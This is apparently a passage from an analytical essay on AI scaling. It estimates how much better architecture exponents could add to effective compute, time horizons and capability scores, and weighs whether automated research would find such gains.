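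Two changes account for 88 per cent of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and data to the Chinchilla split contributes a factor of 3.7. The two changes would still account for more than half if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured. A more serious weakness, which Epoch AI points out, is that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

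Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a constant twofold gain. Without any new inventions, efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how an observer who sees the advantage over an old baseline grow every year may credit a steady flow of inventions, when a single invention and more compute would explain it.

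A forecast that treats the two trends as independent goes wrong when compute growth changes, because it leaves the 63 per cent unchanged. That figure comes from compute growing 4.1-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the same power law would give about 27 per cent.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their formula has a single k for all models, and they didn't have enough data to test whether efficiency improves faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. If capability depended only on loss, a better exponent would raise k in proportion. But a 5 per cent rise would be too small to detect in their data, where k varies by a factor of 1.7 across three model families from the same company.

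### Two projections

Suppose a developer switches to an architecture with a better exponent and then increases training compute by a factor g every year. In terms of the old architecture, effective compute grows each year by

g^(γ_new/γ_old)

Chen and colleagues' multiplier rises from 1.6 at 10^20 operations to a projected 2.7 at 10^25, which implies an exponent about 5 per cent larger. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 5^1.05, or about 5.4, instead of 5, a gain of about 8 per cent a year.

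If the exponent doubled, effective compute would grow by 5², or 25 times a year, so the better exponent would add a factor of 5. This is the right factor for a forecast because a developer with the better architecture would presumably spend the whole budget on it. The factor would be only 2.2 if the old architecture's budget grew fivefold and the new one used just enough compute to match its performance. The new architecture would then need √5, or 2.2, times as much compute each year, and its multiplier would grow by the same factor.

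If the strongest claim for KANs held for language, the compute exponent would roughly double, since the data exponent limits how far it can rise. Nobody has measured anything like this in a language model. The table also includes an intermediate case, a rise from 1/6 to 1/5. Under Liu and Gore's law, this is the most that better layers could achieve without also reducing the losses due to width and training time.

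| Compute exponent | Extra effective compute per year | Extra after five years | Time horizon after three years, relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent larger | 1.08 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 20 per cent larger | 1.38 times | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| Doubled | 5 times | 3,125 times | 20 times |

The last column uses Ho and colleagues' conversion from compute to time horizons. None of the figures include the one-off gain from switching architectures.

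An extra 8 per cent a year is small compared with existing estimates of the efficiency gain. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, ordinary progress delivers 8 per cent in about two weeks. Even at Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57 times a year, it takes about two months. The extra 8 per cent would shorten the time horizon's doubling time from 4.1 months to 4.0. The one-off gain from the switch matters more, because a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 operations equals nearly seven months of progress at the sixfold rate.

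On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, doubling the exponent would add almost as much every year as all other improvements in algorithms and data. The time horizon would then double in less than three months. This effect is still smaller than the uncertainty about the current rate of those improvements, which Ho and colleagues put anywhere between 1 and 50 times a year.

### From loss to measured capability

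These projections assume that a lower loss brings a predictable gain in capability. This held in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where their growing models did slightly better on language tests than standard transformers with the same loss. But they only compared similar models trained on the same text.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, so losses on different texts aren't comparable, and Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores. Better text can improve a model's abilities without changing how fast its loss falls. When Chen and colleagues switched from general web text to text filtered for educational value, performance on language tests improved by a constant factor, while the growing architecture's advantage in the exponent stayed about the same.

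Training after pretraining weakens the link further. GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. With k at 0.168, that gap corresponds to 28 times the effective compute, yet GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. From October 2024, every model that advanced the frontier on this scale was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. A forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low.

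Benchmark scores don't rise linearly with capability either. In Ho and colleagues' model, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the effect of a given improvement depends on the test. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds 0.17 units of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, that would raise a score of 50 per cent to 70 per cent, but a score of 99.3 per cent only to 99.7 per cent.

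Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index cover a wider range than single benchmarks, but they also have limits. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explain 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but one number can't represent every skill. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than their overall scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest models have already reached.

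The Epoch Capabilities Index still has room to rise. By Epoch AI's figures, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for the whole period since September 2024.

### Counting the same gain twice

Such trends already include the effects of past architectures. When Ho and colleagues measure a rise of 0.55 units a year, the figure includes the transformer's growing advantage over older designs, along with every improvement in normalisation, optimizers and data adopted during the period. Someone who extrapolates this trend and then adds 8 per cent a year for a better architecture assumes that all the old sources of progress will continue and that the new one will add to them. But past progress also consisted of new methods replacing old ones, so a modest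 gain may only keep the trend going.

A gain accelerates the trend only if it is larger than the gains it replaces. Ho and colleagues found one such acceleration in their data, from 0.35 capability units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 a year afterwards. They connect the faster progress with reasoning models, although the fitted date is several months before those models appeared.

A better exponent would be harder to detect. An exponent 5 per cent larger would raise the rate from 0.55 units a year to about 0.56, and doubling the exponent would raise it to 0.82, only 1.5 times as fast. Ho and colleagues' test for accelerations is designed to detect changes of at least twofold. In simulations, it usually detected such a change within two or three months when data were moderately noisy, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations without any acceleration.

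### Whether automated research would find better exponents

The case for expecting larger gains rests mainly on AI systems taking over AI research. Economic models of this process use a number r, the return to research effort. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, efficiency more than doubles each time, so the same hardware can run more or better AI researchers, who achieve the next doubling sooner. Progress could then accelerate without more hardware. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. According to Epoch AI, some of them assume that efficiency only triples each year, and a faster rate would raise those estimates.

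Automated researchers also have untested ideas to try. Chen and colleagues increased only a model's depth during training. They suggest also increasing its width, context length or number of experts, any of which might improve the exponent further. Liu and Gore consider current exponents fixed, but accept that architectures with better exponents may exist outside the present class.

The opposing case is that finding a better exponent takes compute as well as ideas. Gundlach and colleagues note that a change whose benefit grows with scale may look modest or even harmful in small experiments. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A limit on compute would therefore slow the discovery of better exponents and reduce the benefit from those already known.

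This limit may be weaker for changes like those of Chen and colleagues, whose effects were visible between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. Their largest run used 1.23 × 10^21, so training a single model at 10^25 takes as much compute as about 8,000 such runs. That is enough to screen many ideas, but not to confirm that their benefits last to 10^25.

Better constants may also help more than a slightly better exponent. In Liu and Gore's law, halving the constant for data lowers the reducible loss by 29 per cent, as much as using 8 times the compute would at any budget. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 5 per cent larger exponent would take about 26 years to produce the same gain. Patel and Han's results also favour data over architecture, at least for small models. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. They think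 better architectures have helped mainly by making training possible at larger scales, which doesn't show up as an efficiency gain.

Progress that depends on better data isn't necessarily slow. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many data improvements by trial and error. However, most of the text collections Patel and Han studied are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better selection can help. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration driven by AI research but probably not stop it.

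Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that compute is the bottleneck. It describes a rapid acceleration from software alone as less likely than not, but gives about a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

### Early signs of a real change

Since a better exponent would hardly show in the overall trends at first, early evidence would have to come from direct comparisons of architectures. Three results would be especially informative:

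- The compute multiplier keeps rising over several orders of magnitude, with both architectures trained at every budget. An exponent 5 per cent larger raises the multiplier by only about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, so a narrow range can't distinguish it from imperfect tuning. A multiplier well above 3 would also rule out the possibility that the new design only removes the loss due to limited depth in Liu and Gore's law.
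- Other teams find the same difference in slope with different text, and with a baseline that they have tuned as carefully as the new design.
- The advantage grows in training time and cost as well as in operations. Chen and colleagues' variants pass this test so far, whereas the original KANs were much slower to train than MLPs.

The gain should also appear in benchmark scores. If developers released a new model in several sizes, all trained with the same recipe, researchers could estimate k for that family and compare it with k for older ones. Doubling the exponent would raise k from about 0.17 to 0.34, well outside the range of the Llama families.
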